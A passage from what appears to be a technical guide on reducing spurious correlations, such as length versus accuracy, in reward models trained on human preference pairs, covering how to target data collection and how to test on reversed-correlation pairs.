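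3. Find the weak directions that matter. For near-even votes, each direction contributes about 4/(nλ) to the average squared error on the test pairs. The contributions here are 0.002 and 0.040, so the contrast between accuracy and length causes 95% of the error. Reading the test pairs that differ most along a weak direction can help to identify what it represents. If people don't care about any of the qualities involved, a few votes may be enough to confirm that.

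4. Collect pairs along those directions. Suppose the target is a typical error of 0.1 on the test pairs, down from 0.205. About 200 pairs with δ = (1, −1) would achieve this, compared with about 3,200 more ordinary pairs. Developers can first search for natural examples, then generate or edit responses if they can't find enough. They should collect some random pairs as well.

5. Test on data with the correlation reversed. The test should contain new pairs in which the more accurate answer is usually shorter, with labels from people and not from the reward model being tested. With 1,000 such pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points.

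Reversed pairs are often harder, so lower accuracy on them than on ordinary pairs does not prove that a gap remains. It is better to compare models trained with and without the new pairs, using the same total number of labels. If the new pairs don't improve results on the reversed test, the network's features may not capture a response's accuracy, or the labellers may be missing the errors. Checking the labels against known errors, and testing whether a simple classifier can predict a response's accuracy from the network's features, would help to distinguish these explanations.
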